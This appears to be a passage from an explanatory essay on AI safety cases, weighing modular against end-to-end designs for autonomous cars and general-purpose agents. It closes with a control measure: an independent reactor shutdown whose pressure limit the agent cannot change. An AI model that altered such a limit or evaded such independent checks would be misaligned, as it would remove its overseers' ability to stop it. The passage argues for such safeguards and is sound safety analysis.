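Safety cases can also become a paperwork exercise. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence because building a case for safety can distort their judgement. Feakins and colleagues reply that developers making a good safety case collect evidence about risk throughout development. Developers also have to look for evidence against their case, since they have a strong commercial interest in its conclusion.

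### Should high-risk uses keep to divisible designs?

The main argument for divisible designs is that they make rare failures easier to test for. As explained earlier, redundant channels that fail independently need far fewer trials than a complete car. After an accident, engineers can also find the part that failed and often correct it without changing everything else. Supporters can argue, without claiming that modular cars are safer today, that a manufacturer should be able to explain any mistake that could kill someone and show that the correction worked.

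Those who favour evidence for the whole system reply that passengers and pedestrians face the risks of the whole car. Testing the whole car covers interactions between its parts and avoids the extra trials needed when engineers divide a target among tasks. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts that current methods for assuring separate modules will reach their limits in fully autonomous cars, partly because they don't account for circular reasoning. It suggests a combination in which developers train the modules together but keep them open to inspection.

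For cars, whole-system evidence can plausibly replace much of the division of driving software into separate functions, because the task is stable, crashes are visible, and fleets provide a lot of data. This evidence is weakest for rare, fatal errors and soon after an update. An independent braking system with its own requirement would help most in those cases. The evidence therefore does not support banning end-to-end networks, or approving one without separate protection on the basis of good benchmark results.

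The case for division is stronger for general-purpose agents. A chemical company that lets an agent adjust a reactor can't collect representative evidence for tasks the company hasn't thought of yet. But it can still specify the pressure at which an independent system must shut the reactor down, and prevent the agent from changing that limit.
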